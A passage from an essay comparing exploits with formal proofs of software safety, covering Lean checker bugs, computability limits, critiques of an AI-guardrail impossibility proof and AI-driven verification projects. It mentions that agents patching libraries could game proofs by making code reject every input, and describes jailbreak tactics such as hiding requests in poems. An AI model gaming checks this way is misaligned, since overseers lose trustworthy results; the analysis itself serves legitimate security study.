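When a proof's author may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a safe place, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves exactly that theorem, and passes it to one or more checkers. The user must still trust Lean's logic, comparator, the isolation and the theorem's statement, and assume that no bug affects all the checkers.

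In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the same trick could have proved any statement, even under comparator. The bogus proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpted. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. Nanoda's developer had already fixed the nanoda bug.

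We can't rely on one small checker alone, but the damage from a checker bug is easier to repair than it sounds, because proofs are stored as text and anybody can run old ones through the corrected checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models caused a spike in newly discovered checker bugs that year. The Lean community responded by encouraging more checkers, and a public collection now has 36. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that is itself formally verified. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

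A proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon put the new checkers to a severe test. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, written with AI in 17 million lines of Lean, on November 20, 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, but people did have to check that the short formal statement of the hypothesis meant what mathematicians mean by it, which experts had done beforehand.

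Specifications for software seldom get such scrutiny. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written during a public dispute with the company Cryspen, describes an error in Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards. The specification computed a different function from the published standard, so even a complete proof would have certified the wrong function. A proof checker can't detect this mistake because it doesn't take the published standard as input.

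### Can anyone check a universal claim?

Saghir holds that nobody can check a universal claim, and that this follows from logic and isn't a temporary limitation of technology. The three joined points are a counterexample, since they settle a claim about 10³⁰ colorings. The Riemann hypothesis is another. It states that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, of which there are infinitely many, all lie on a single line. One zero off the line would have disproved it, just as one exploit disproves a claim of safety, but finding trillions of zeros on the line hadn't proved it. A proof settled it, and machines checked the proof in about a day.

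The general reply to Saghir is that "this claim has a valid proof" is itself an existential claim. Let Check(π, C) mean that the proof checker accepts the text π as a proof of claim C. The attacker and the defender can then each try to establish a formula of the same form:

∃x Bad(P, x)

∃π Check(π, "∀x ¬Bad(P, x)")

A machine can check both an exploit, which is the witness that a vulnerability exists, and a proof, which is the witness that none does. Saghir accepts most of this, since he gives mathematics as an example of a field where machines check results. His doubt about whether proofs scale is about how much effort they take, which can't be determined from the form of the claim.

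The two formulas are not negations of each other, however. They can't both be true if the checker and its logic are sound, but they can both be false, because some true claims have no proof in a given formal system. A safe program may therefore have no proof of safety, although a vulnerable program always has an exploit, namely the bad input itself. An exploit is never longer than the longest input the program accepts, while a proof can be any length and may take far more work to produce. A proof covers all inputs, but only for the bad states that somebody wrote down and for a model of the machine, whereas an exploit establishes one fact about a real machine.

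Saghir's argument is stronger for the defenders he mostly has in mind, who watch a network for intruders. When someone logs in from an unusual country, their system has to classify the login as a break-in or a business trip. If it wrongly reports "all clear", the defenders may not find out for months. A proof can't help here, because nobody can write a formula that separates every break-in from every business trip. The "all clear" claim can't be checked because it has no precise meaning, and an existential claim as vague as "there is an intruder somewhere" can be just as hard to settle.

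### Excluding attacks that nobody has listed

Schell hoped that a proof would remove the need to list every attack in a specification, and *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (Chlipala, 2026) gives a simple argument that it can. A defender with a precise specification might still worry about having to name every attack, because attackers keep inventing new methods. They can already inject code through an overflowing buffer, hide it in a database query, or build it from fragments of the program's own instructions.

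Suppose a specification forbids at least one behavior, called BAD, that code running on the system could produce, and someone has proved that a program always meets this specification. If some input let an attacker run code of their choice, the attacker could use it to produce BAD. But the proof rules out BAD for every input, so no such input exists, whatever method the attacker might have used.

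Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might define every correct sum or only require every answer to be positive. Proving that the service meets either specification rules out code injection, because injected code could return zero. Similarly, proving that the length-checking program never writes outside the buffer rules out injected code, which could write anywhere, provided the proof covers every write in the whole program.

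The argument is sound and removes a real burden, but it needs a specification that restricts what happens on the inputs an attacker can send. The Lean compression library has a theorem that decompressing a compressed array gives back the original. This covers only data produced by the library's own compressor, and an attacker can write a malicious file by hand. The theorem would still be true if such a file injected code into the decompressor.

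A specification can also exclude injection and still permit serious harm. The copying loop also reads data[i]. If a message is labeled as 200 bytes long but contains only 10, the loop also copies the next 190 bytes in memory. If the program later sends the buffer back, a stranger receives those bytes, much as happened with Heartbleed. The proof remains valid because it covers only writes. Necula's guarantee has a similar gap. It covers what the code does to memory and the result if the code finishes, so a program that runs forever can pass.

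This gap may be one reason large proof efforts still miss bugs. Vaughan (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, summarizes a study by Tobias Philipp in which an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

Timing leaks are harder to rule out. Suppose a login program has a proof that it admits a user exactly when the password is right. If it compares the password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference can find an eight-letter password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. The attacker then logs in with the correct password, which the specification allows. Chlipala mentions timing leaks as something people sometimes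 forget to specify. A defender can add timing to the specification, but then the proof also needs a model of how long each instruction takes.

The argument's most important premise is that the attacker can do anything. The argument can fail when attackers can only overwrite some of a system's stored data, though Chlipala extends it to them, suggesting that either the data didn't matter or changing it gives the attacker an easy way to violate the specification. Suppose a shopping agent's specification forbids only orders above the credit limit, and an attacker can change which supplier the agent prefers. The attacker can send every order to their own overpriced shop without any order exceeding the limit. The stored preference mattered a great deal to the owner, but the specification permits every value it could take. A stricter specification that required the user to approve each order would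 stop the attack. An attacker who can run arbitrary code can violate almost any specification, so proving that a system meets even a weak one is enough to rule out arbitrary code execution. Ruling out more limited kinds of influence takes a specification closer to what the owner wants.

It also matters which components the proof covers. The flawed telnetd passed the user's name to the login program unchanged, which let attackers skip the password. Someone could have correctly proved that telnetd always passes the name unchanged, and the attack would still have worked. To exclude the attack, the specification has to cover telnetd and the login program together. Chlipala likewise recommends end-to-end proofs of systems. He also limits his reassurance about machine-learned components to those that are implementation details, since nobody can yet prove in advance that a learned component will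 not surprise its owner.

### Passing tests and clean reviews

Software teams often cite other evidence that their code is safe, such as coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. But tests with full coverage can still miss a flaw, as the faulty length check shows. A test with n = 100 passes the check and runs the copying loop, and a test with n = 300 fails the check and triggers the rejection. Together they execute every line and take both branches, but neither exposes the flaw because it appears only for four other values of n.

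An AI reviewer's report that it found no bugs is also weaker than a proof, because it gives others nothing to check. In *Bad Epoll*, Chung describes a timing bug in the part of Linux that lets a program wait for events on many files or connections at once. The bug lets an ordinary program take full control of desktops, servers and Android devices. Anthropic's Mythos had found another timing bug in the same code but missed this one.

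A clean review is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the reviewer finds bugs that are there. In Anthropic's logic-bug experiment, the model that wrote informal correctness proofs without knowing the rule found 8 of 21 bugs. Suppose half the programs of some kind contain one bug each, and a reviewer finds bugs at that rate and never raises a false alarm. A clean review then lowers the chance that a program has a bug only from 50 to 38 percent. If the reviewer found 90 percent of bugs, the chance would fall to 9 percent. But researchers can measure these rates only on bugs that somebody has already found, and the rate for undiscovered bugs may well be lower.

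## Limits from computability and complexity theory

Every vulnerable program has an exploit, but there may be no proof that a safe program is safe. This part of the asymmetry is a theorem about idealized programs, which can take inputs of any length and run for any length of time. It follows from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### A search that finds every exploit

If a program may run forever on some inputs, an attacker can't test it by running each input to the end before trying the next. Instead, the attacker can work in rounds, running the program on each of the first k inputs for k steps in round k. Suppose the only exploit is the 40th input, which reaches the bad state at step 1,000. The attacker finds it in round 1,000, after at most 1² + 2² + … + 1,000² steps, or about 334 million.

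The same search eventually finds an exploit for any vulnerable program, but it never ends on a safe one. An attacker who has finished a billion rounds without success still can't tell whether the next one will succeed. Logicians call a question semi-decidable if a mechanical search eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

### Why no proof system covers every safe program

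Turing's result is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H predicts about it, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

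Any program M can be put in a wrapper that runs it in a simulator, where M cannot touch the real memory. If M stops, the wrapper writes one byte outside a buffer. The wrapper therefore has an exploit exactly when M stops, so a method that could decide, for every program, whether it has an exploit would also solve the halting problem.

Every sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true claims, lacks a proof for some program that has no exploit. Suppose instead that a sound system could prove every true claim that a program has no exploit. A computer could then alternate between searching for an exploit and running the proof checker on every possible text in order of length. For any program, one of the two searches would eventually succeed, and the computer would have decided whether the program has an exploit. No procedure can do that for all programs, so no such proof system exists.

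| Program | Exploit search | Proof search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | succeeds | runs forever | an exploit |
| Safe, with a proof in this system | runs forever | succeeds | a proof |
| Safe, with no proof in this system | runs forever | runs forever | no answer, ever |

No vulnerable program belongs in the last row, and this is the only asymmetry between the two searches. Someone watching both searches can't in general tell whether the program belongs in that row or whether one of the searches will succeed if given more time.

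Kurt Gödel had found the corresponding limit in mathematics five years before Turing. As *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) states it, any sufficiently expressive formal system leaves some true statements without a proof. Gödel's work also provides an example of a program in the last row. The program goes through all texts, tests each one as a Lean proof that 0 = 1, and writes outside a buffer if it finds one. If Lean's logic is consistent, the program is safe. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so Lean can't prove that the program is safe. (With the faulty kernel of July 2026, the program would eventually have found a "proof" and overflowed the buffer.) A stronger system can prove this program safe but, if consistent, can't do the same for a program that searches for contradictions in that stronger system.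 The theorem limits each proof system and does not identify any program whose safety no system can prove.

Even for a very short program, a proof of safety can exist and still be extremely hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if a certain inequality holds for every whole number above 5,040. A program of a few dozen lines can test these numbers one by one and overflow a buffer at the first failure. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether such a program was safe.

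### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result about stopping to other properties of a program's behavior. He proved that no procedure can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does. A property concerns behavior if any two programs that give the same results on every input either both have it or both lack it. For example, "never returns a negative number" is a property of behavior, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not.

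The proof uses another wrapper. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has the property. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then runs Q on the input. If M stops, the new program gives the same results as Q, so it has the property. If M runs forever, so does the new program, and it lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

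Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not cover writes outside a buffer, because two programs can return the same results even if only one of them makes such a write. The earlier wrapper covers that case directly.

The theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for one particular program, or a procedure that errs only on the side of caution. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the same reasoning to guardrails, programs that decide which other programs an AI agent may run. In the paper's terms, a guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a guardrail that blocks everything is sound and one that blocks nothing is complete. Necula's operating system makes a useful compromise by refusing any packet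 filter that comes without a valid proof. It rejects some harmless filters, but it never has to decide whether an arbitrary filter is safe.

### When inputs and running times are bounded

A real computer has finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. A machine with 1 gigabyte of memory can hold 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different contents. A defender could in principle examine them all, but that number has about 2.4 billion digits, so doing so is impossible in practice. For bounded programs, the important limit is the length of the certificates.

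If a program's input is limited to n bits and its running time to t steps, the question of whether some input drives it into a bad state belongs to the class NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Here the certificate is an exploit, which is at most n bits long and takes at most t steps to check. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Is the program safe within these limits?" belongs to coNP, because an exploit proves that the answer is no.

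Within such limits, every safe program has a short, quickly checkable proof of safety if and only if NP = coNP. To prove one direction, take a program built from a logical formula, which combines variables that can each be true or false, as in "(a or b) and (not a or c)". The program reads a value for each variable and writes outside a buffer if these values make the formula true. Each exploit is then a solution of the formula, and the program is safe exactly when the formula has no solution. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that any question in NP can be translated into a formula of this kind. So if every safe program had a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, every "no" answer to an NP question would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, some proof system provides short proofs for every true claim of absence within these limits.

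A certificate may exist without being easy to find. Whether a claim has a proof of at most m symbols is an NP question, since the proof would be the certificate. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, notes that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. Exploits would then be equally easy to find. In the worst case, then, searching for a short proof is the same kind of problem as searching for a short exploit. The attacker's only advantage in complexity theory is that a short exploit is guaranteed to exist whenever the attacker's claim is true.

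### Whether NP equals coNP is still open

Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved that they differ or that they are equal. If P equaled NP, then NP would equal coNP, because a fast method for finding out whether the answer is yes also finds out whether it is no. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Fortnow still described the P versus NP question as open on December 3 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a self-published status page, listed the related questions about proof length as open on December 5.

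Researchers have proved that some weak proof systems lack short proofs of certain true claims. A standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Resolution, a simple system that repeatedly combines two "or" statements into a third, needs exponentially long proofs of this principle, while a counting argument proves it in one line. For stronger systems, including ordinary textbook logic for true-or-false variables, no one knows whether every true claim has a short proof.

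In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which resembles P ≠ NP but is a different statement, about the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP, or even the weaker statement about true-or-false circuits that most closely resembles VP ≠ VNP.

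Random testing can work well on the algebraic version of a hard logical problem, as one of Fortnow's examples shows. Deciding whether any input makes a simple logical formula true is as hard as any problem in NP. The algebraic version is to decide whether an arithmetic expression simplifies to something other than zero. If the expression is a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 and each variable gets a random whole number from 0 to 9,999, the result is zero at most 1 percent of the time. Nearly every input is therefore a witness that the polynomial is nonzero, whereas only four of the 4.3 billion inputs to the 32-bit length check were bad.

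Experts disagree about when P versus NP might be resolved. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof that P ≠ NP, by human or machine. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a 96 percent probability that P ≠ NP and declines to guess whether a proof is a day or a year away.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the long-held assumption that solving formulas with three variables per clause takes time 2ᶜⁿ in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's exponent as roughly a constant times n × log log n / √log n. The saving is tiny at any realistic size. With a million variables, logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. The method takes no longer to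 establish that a formula has no solution than to establish that it has one. Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the solvers people already use.

### One coloring and 200 terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem illustrates how unequal the certificates can be. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The problem is to determine for which N the numbers from 1 to N can each be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

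A program could read a red-blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to N and write outside a buffer if no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one color. For N = 7,824, such a coloring exists and is an exploit. It takes 978 bytes at one bit per number, and a computer can check it against all 9,465 triples in less than a second. For N = 7,825, the program is safe, because every one of its 2⁷⁸²⁵ inputs contains a triple of a single color. The proof of this takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much as the exploit.

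Heule and colleagues produced the proof with SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions of logical formulas and can output a proof when there is none. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They wrote the problem as a formula with one variable per number and two conditions per triple, one to exclude all red and the other to exclude all blue.
2. They simplified it. A number that occurs in only one triple can always take a color that satisfies that triple, so the triple can go. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. Since the two colors are interchangeable, they also fixed the color of 2,520.
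3. They split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixes the colors of between 12 and 49 numbers, and split every case again.
4. A solver refuted each case and wrote out its reasoning, and a separate program checked the result. The last check confirmed that the million cases leave no coloring out.

The search took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processors, and the check took another 16,000. Even compressed, the proof filled 14 terabytes, so the team published only the list of cases, which takes up 68 gigabytes. Anyone who wants to check the result must first regenerate the proof, which takes about 13,000 processor hours.

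Another team later repeated the check with a formally verified checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that converting the proof expanded it to 389 terabytes, and that checking it then took 2,608 processor days, roughly four times as long as the original check. The checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. Both teams had to trust that the formula correctly expressed the problem.

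There is a short explanation of why 7,825 is impossible. In every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one color, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both pairs form a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, which therefore can't take either color. Anyone can check the two sums of squares with a calculator. But the explanation isn't a short proof, because the statement about every valid coloring is another universal claim, and the evidence for it is again an enormous computation.

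Nobody has shown that the proof has to be this long, and Heule and colleagues ask whether a proof that people can read exists. They had already cut their estimate of the total work from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000 by adjusting how the solver chose its cases. The number of possible inputs is also a poor guide to the length of a proof. The proof for the length check is short because the program treats all possible data alike, while the known proof about colorings is long because nobody has found a comparable regularity in Pythagorean triples.

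### Hard cases and ordinary code

These theorems give little indication of how hard it is to analyze the programs people normally write. The wrapper in the halting argument is hard to analyze because it can contain any program, and the coloring program is hard because it encodes an open problem in mathematics. A programmer who writes a copying loop usually has a reason to believe that it stays inside the buffer, and that reason has to be short enough for the programmer to think of it. The reason may be wrong, as it was in the length check, but either a short proof or a short exploit can usually be found. Fortnow similarly points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing solvers handle all the formulas anyone cares about. Hardware designers have used such solvers for years to check their circuits.

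In the worst case, attackers can also lack a practical way to find an exploit, even when one exists and is easy to check. Suppose a program writes outside a buffer only if the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary, equals one particular value. Someone who picked a secret input and built its hash into the program has an exploit that anyone could check instantly. Everyone else would need around 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find an exploit with publicly known methods.

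### The defender can choose the program

The most important reply to all these limits is that a defender doesn't need to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe. Someone who is designing a system needs only one program that does the job and has a proof:

∃P ∃π Check(π, "P does its job, and ∀x ¬Bad(P, x)")

The claim has to include the program's job, because a program that rejects every message is safe but useless. P is now existentially quantified, so the designer, too, is looking for a witness, consisting of a program and its proof. If the proof is hard to find, the designer can change the program, as the owner of the length-checking program did.

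For some bad states the change can be automatic. A compiler can insert a test before every write and stop the program if the write would land outside the buffer. A short argument then proves that no program compiled this way ever writes outside a buffer. The proof covers even the wrapper around M. No algorithm can decide in general whether M stops, but if it does, the inserted test blocks the write that follows, so the defender can prove the wrapper safe without knowing whether M stops.

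With these tests, the program stops when it receives a hostile message, which may be unacceptable in a pacemaker or a telephone exchange. The tests also take time to run, and they work only for bad states that the program can recognize just before they happen. A designer can test for a write outside a buffer but has no similar test for a password check that leaks information through its timing.

Programming languages can also restrict what people write. Lean normally accepts a function for use in proofs only if it comes with a proof that the function always finishes. Lean therefore rejects some functions that do always finish, and programmers have to rewrite them or supply a better argument. Rice's theorem makes some such rejections unavoidable, but a programmer who can rewrite the function loses little.

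Developers who are free to choose which program to write still can't always write one that they can prove correct. Some jobs are impossible for any program, such as deciding for every file whether running it could ever cause harm. Other jobs have a correct program, but the chosen proof system can't prove it correct. One example, which few customers ask for, is a program that prints 1 if Lean's logic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The correct program is presumably the one that prints 1, but Lean can't prove that.

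### Defenders who inherit their programs

The reply works best for new software, but most defenders are responsible for programs that other people wrote long ago. For them, P is fixed, and they again want to prove ∀x ¬Bad(P, x).

A claim that a program has no vulnerabilities often can't be proved because it is false. Linux contained the flaw that Chung described, so no sound method could have proved Linux free of such flaws before that one was fixed. The proof fails in such cases because of the bug, not because of undecidability, and the maintainers have to fix the bug and try again.

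A defender can instead replace the old program with a new one that has been proved free of vulnerabilities, but must then establish a second universal claim, that the new program does everything users need from the old one. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, and the old program may have no specification to compare the new one with. Users sometimes depend on behavior that the old program's developers never intended.

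Isolating the old program takes less work than rewriting it, and Schell proposed the security kernel for this purpose. If a proven kernel controls every access to a payroll file, the defender can show, without analyzing the old program, that it never alters the file. The program may still crash or corrupt its own data. Inherited code therefore weakens, but does not refute, the reply that defenders can choose which program to verify. How much it weakens that reply depends on how much work rewriting and isolation take, which the decidability theorems don't measure.

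### Vassilev's argument about AI guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Gödel's theorem. If it worked, one might expect a similar argument to show that no finite set of checks can protect an ordinary program.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that verifies proofs of statements about them. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

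1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless request about the weather.
2. For a prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many algorithms have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some forbidden x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
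4. The search program itself is short, since only the number n in it varies, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is shorter than n yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

So for large n, the checker can't verify any statement of this form, although infinitely many are true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest algorithm that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without that length. The search in step 3 even assumes a way to recognize which prompts are forbidden, which is most of what a perfect guardrail would do.

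A system that accepts ten fixed questions about train times and blocks everything else shows the gap. The argument applies to its checker as much as to any other, but no adversarial prompt gets through. Such a system is of little use as a general assistant, and a valid impossibility result would have to take usefulness into account. The theorem in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* does so by requiring a guardrail to let every harmless program through. This makes its conclusion weaker, since it doesn't rule out a guardrail that stops every attack but also blocks some legitimate work.

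Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, but it has the same gap. Since there are finitely many possible prompts, a complete table of which ones to block exists in principle, though no one could write it down.

The paper's discussion of language gives a better reason to doubt guardrails. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the words alone aren't enough to tell which. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem or spread it over a long conversation. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This evidence is enough, without Gödel's theorems, to support the announcement's practical advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when they fail.

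In the same announcement, Vassilev contrasts AI systems with "traditional deterministic software" and attributes the new difficulty to the AI systems' use of human language as input. Inputs to ordinary software often have an exact meaning. For example, the finite rule "reject the message if n is greater than 252" stops every message that would overflow the buffer, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

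## What exploits and proofs cost to produce and to check

The theorems on computability don't establish how much work it takes to prove a particular program safe. For years the usual reference point was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do). It resembles the security kernel that Schell asked for. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*, seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 220 working days a year, 20 person-years of verification works out to about two proved lines of C per person per day.

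Other projects had similar overheads. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proof is eight times as long as the compiler.

Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes spending days on proofs of quite simple facts, and sometimes finding after many hours that the statement was false. Programmers had tried to automate the work with solvers related to the SAT solvers that settled the coloring problem. These solvers can prove simple steps without help, but on other steps they may run for hours with no sign of whether they will finish, so people who rely on them learn to write programs that avoid the solver's weaknesses.

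Language models help because a proof doesn't have to be elegant. Once the statement is right, any proof the checker accepts will do, so a model's proof can be long and ugly. But Langley notes that a badly organized proof is hard to repair after the program changes, and that a very complicated one can use up the checker's memory.

### Turning fuzzing harnesses into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published a large test of this idea. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software, so each already had at least one harness. The teams turned 239 harness entry points into theorems. Lim and colleagues describe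 how the conversion works:

1. The pipeline takes a library and its harness as they are. The harness receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library.
2. It compiles both, together with everything else they need, into a single executable for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The compiler adds a memory-error detector and a second detector for operations that the C language leaves undefined, so either kind of error crashes the program.
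3. It combines the executable with two formal models, one of what each RISC-V instruction does and one of how Linux runs a program. From these it generates the theorem that the executable never crashes. Nobody writes any part of that theorem by hand.
4. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, a proof language comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If the agent discovers a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem for the patched executable, and the agent proves that one.

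In the notation used earlier, with P as the executable, each theorem has the form

∀x (size(x) < 64 MB → ¬Bad(P, x))

Bad(P, x) holds if, on input x, P makes an illegal memory access, fails an assertion or otherwise doesn't end normally. The theorem covers every memory layout and every response from the operating system that the models allow. The number of inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

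A fuzzer that runs the same harness searches for an x that makes Bad(P, x) true. The detector that certifies a crash for the fuzzer also defines the bad state for the proof. Apart from the size limit and the choice of processor, the prover's claim is therefore the negation of the fuzzer's, which is rare in comparisons of testing with proof.

Letting an agent patch the library gives it some of the designer's freedom to choose a program that is easy to prove safe. It also makes cheating easy, because a library that rejects every input never crashes. To discourage this, the teams penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

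A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines. For cJSON, a small library that reads a common data format, 391 lines of C needed some 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 per line of C. The proof covers the whole executable, including the harness, the standard C library and the detectors' checks, which makes the ratio look far worse than seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of C. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts such an executable at about 18,000 instructions, so a typical proof would have roughly 33 lines per instruction, which is not very far from seL4's ratio.

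The agents found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove the code had none. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because small inputs run faster. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and now has a CVE identifier, according to OpenNET. Fuzzing also missed five of the seven bugs planted for the experiment.

Generating the proofs is still expensive. Lim and colleagues list two extensions that would make it cheaper: using fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and reusing proofs about code that many libraries share. Their main objection is that a fuzzing harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to a library, so the proof covers only that sequence and not the other ways programs use the library.

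They propose harnesses that turn the input into any legal sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries as open challenges. These are harder to prove safe because the proof must cover sequences of any length and the state the library keeps between calls. The low cost of the October experiment is therefore partly due to the modest claims it had to prove.

### Proofs about liblzma, x86 programs and Signal

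In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) describe in detail what such proofs involve. They verified part of liblzma, the compression library behind the xz tools. They first considered the database SQLite and several other programs, but these were too large or used C features their tools could not handle.

In this project, people wrote a contract for each function, stating what its caller must guarantee and what the function then guarantees. AI agents then proved that more than 20 functions satisfy their contracts. This took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days, on a machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. The largest proof covers the decoder's central function, which is 338 lines of C, or 1,934 after macro expansion. The proof is 183,268 lines long.

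No agent could fit a proof of that size in its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. A typical session produced a few hundred proof steps before the window was full, so each agent left notes for the next. A coordinating agent assigned the work and rechecked the results. To let several agents work on one proof, the team wrote a tool that extracts a single unproved goal, with all its assumptions, into a separate file. Such a goal could fill more than 100,000 lines, and the agents were told not to read it.

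The result is stronger than the October theorems about fuzzing harnesses in that it covers every caller that respects a contract and relates the function's output to a mathematical model of the decoder. But unlike those theorems, it doesn't establish that the function finishes. The team had to rewrite one unusual loop in a form that its tools support.

| Code | Lines of C | Lines of proof | Proof per line of C |
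|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| liblzma's main decoding function | 338 | 183,268 | 542 |
| cJSON, as a RISC-V executable | 391 | about 630,000 | about 1,600 |

The last column measures very different things and is a poor guide to the effort a proof takes. People wrote seL4's proof at about 10,000 lines per person-year. Agents wrote the much longer proofs in the other two rows, and a team that never has to read a proof has little reason to keep it short.

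The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on x86, the instruction set that most desktops and servers use instead of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86. Zellic and V12 started the project in mid-September and announced the proof on October 30.

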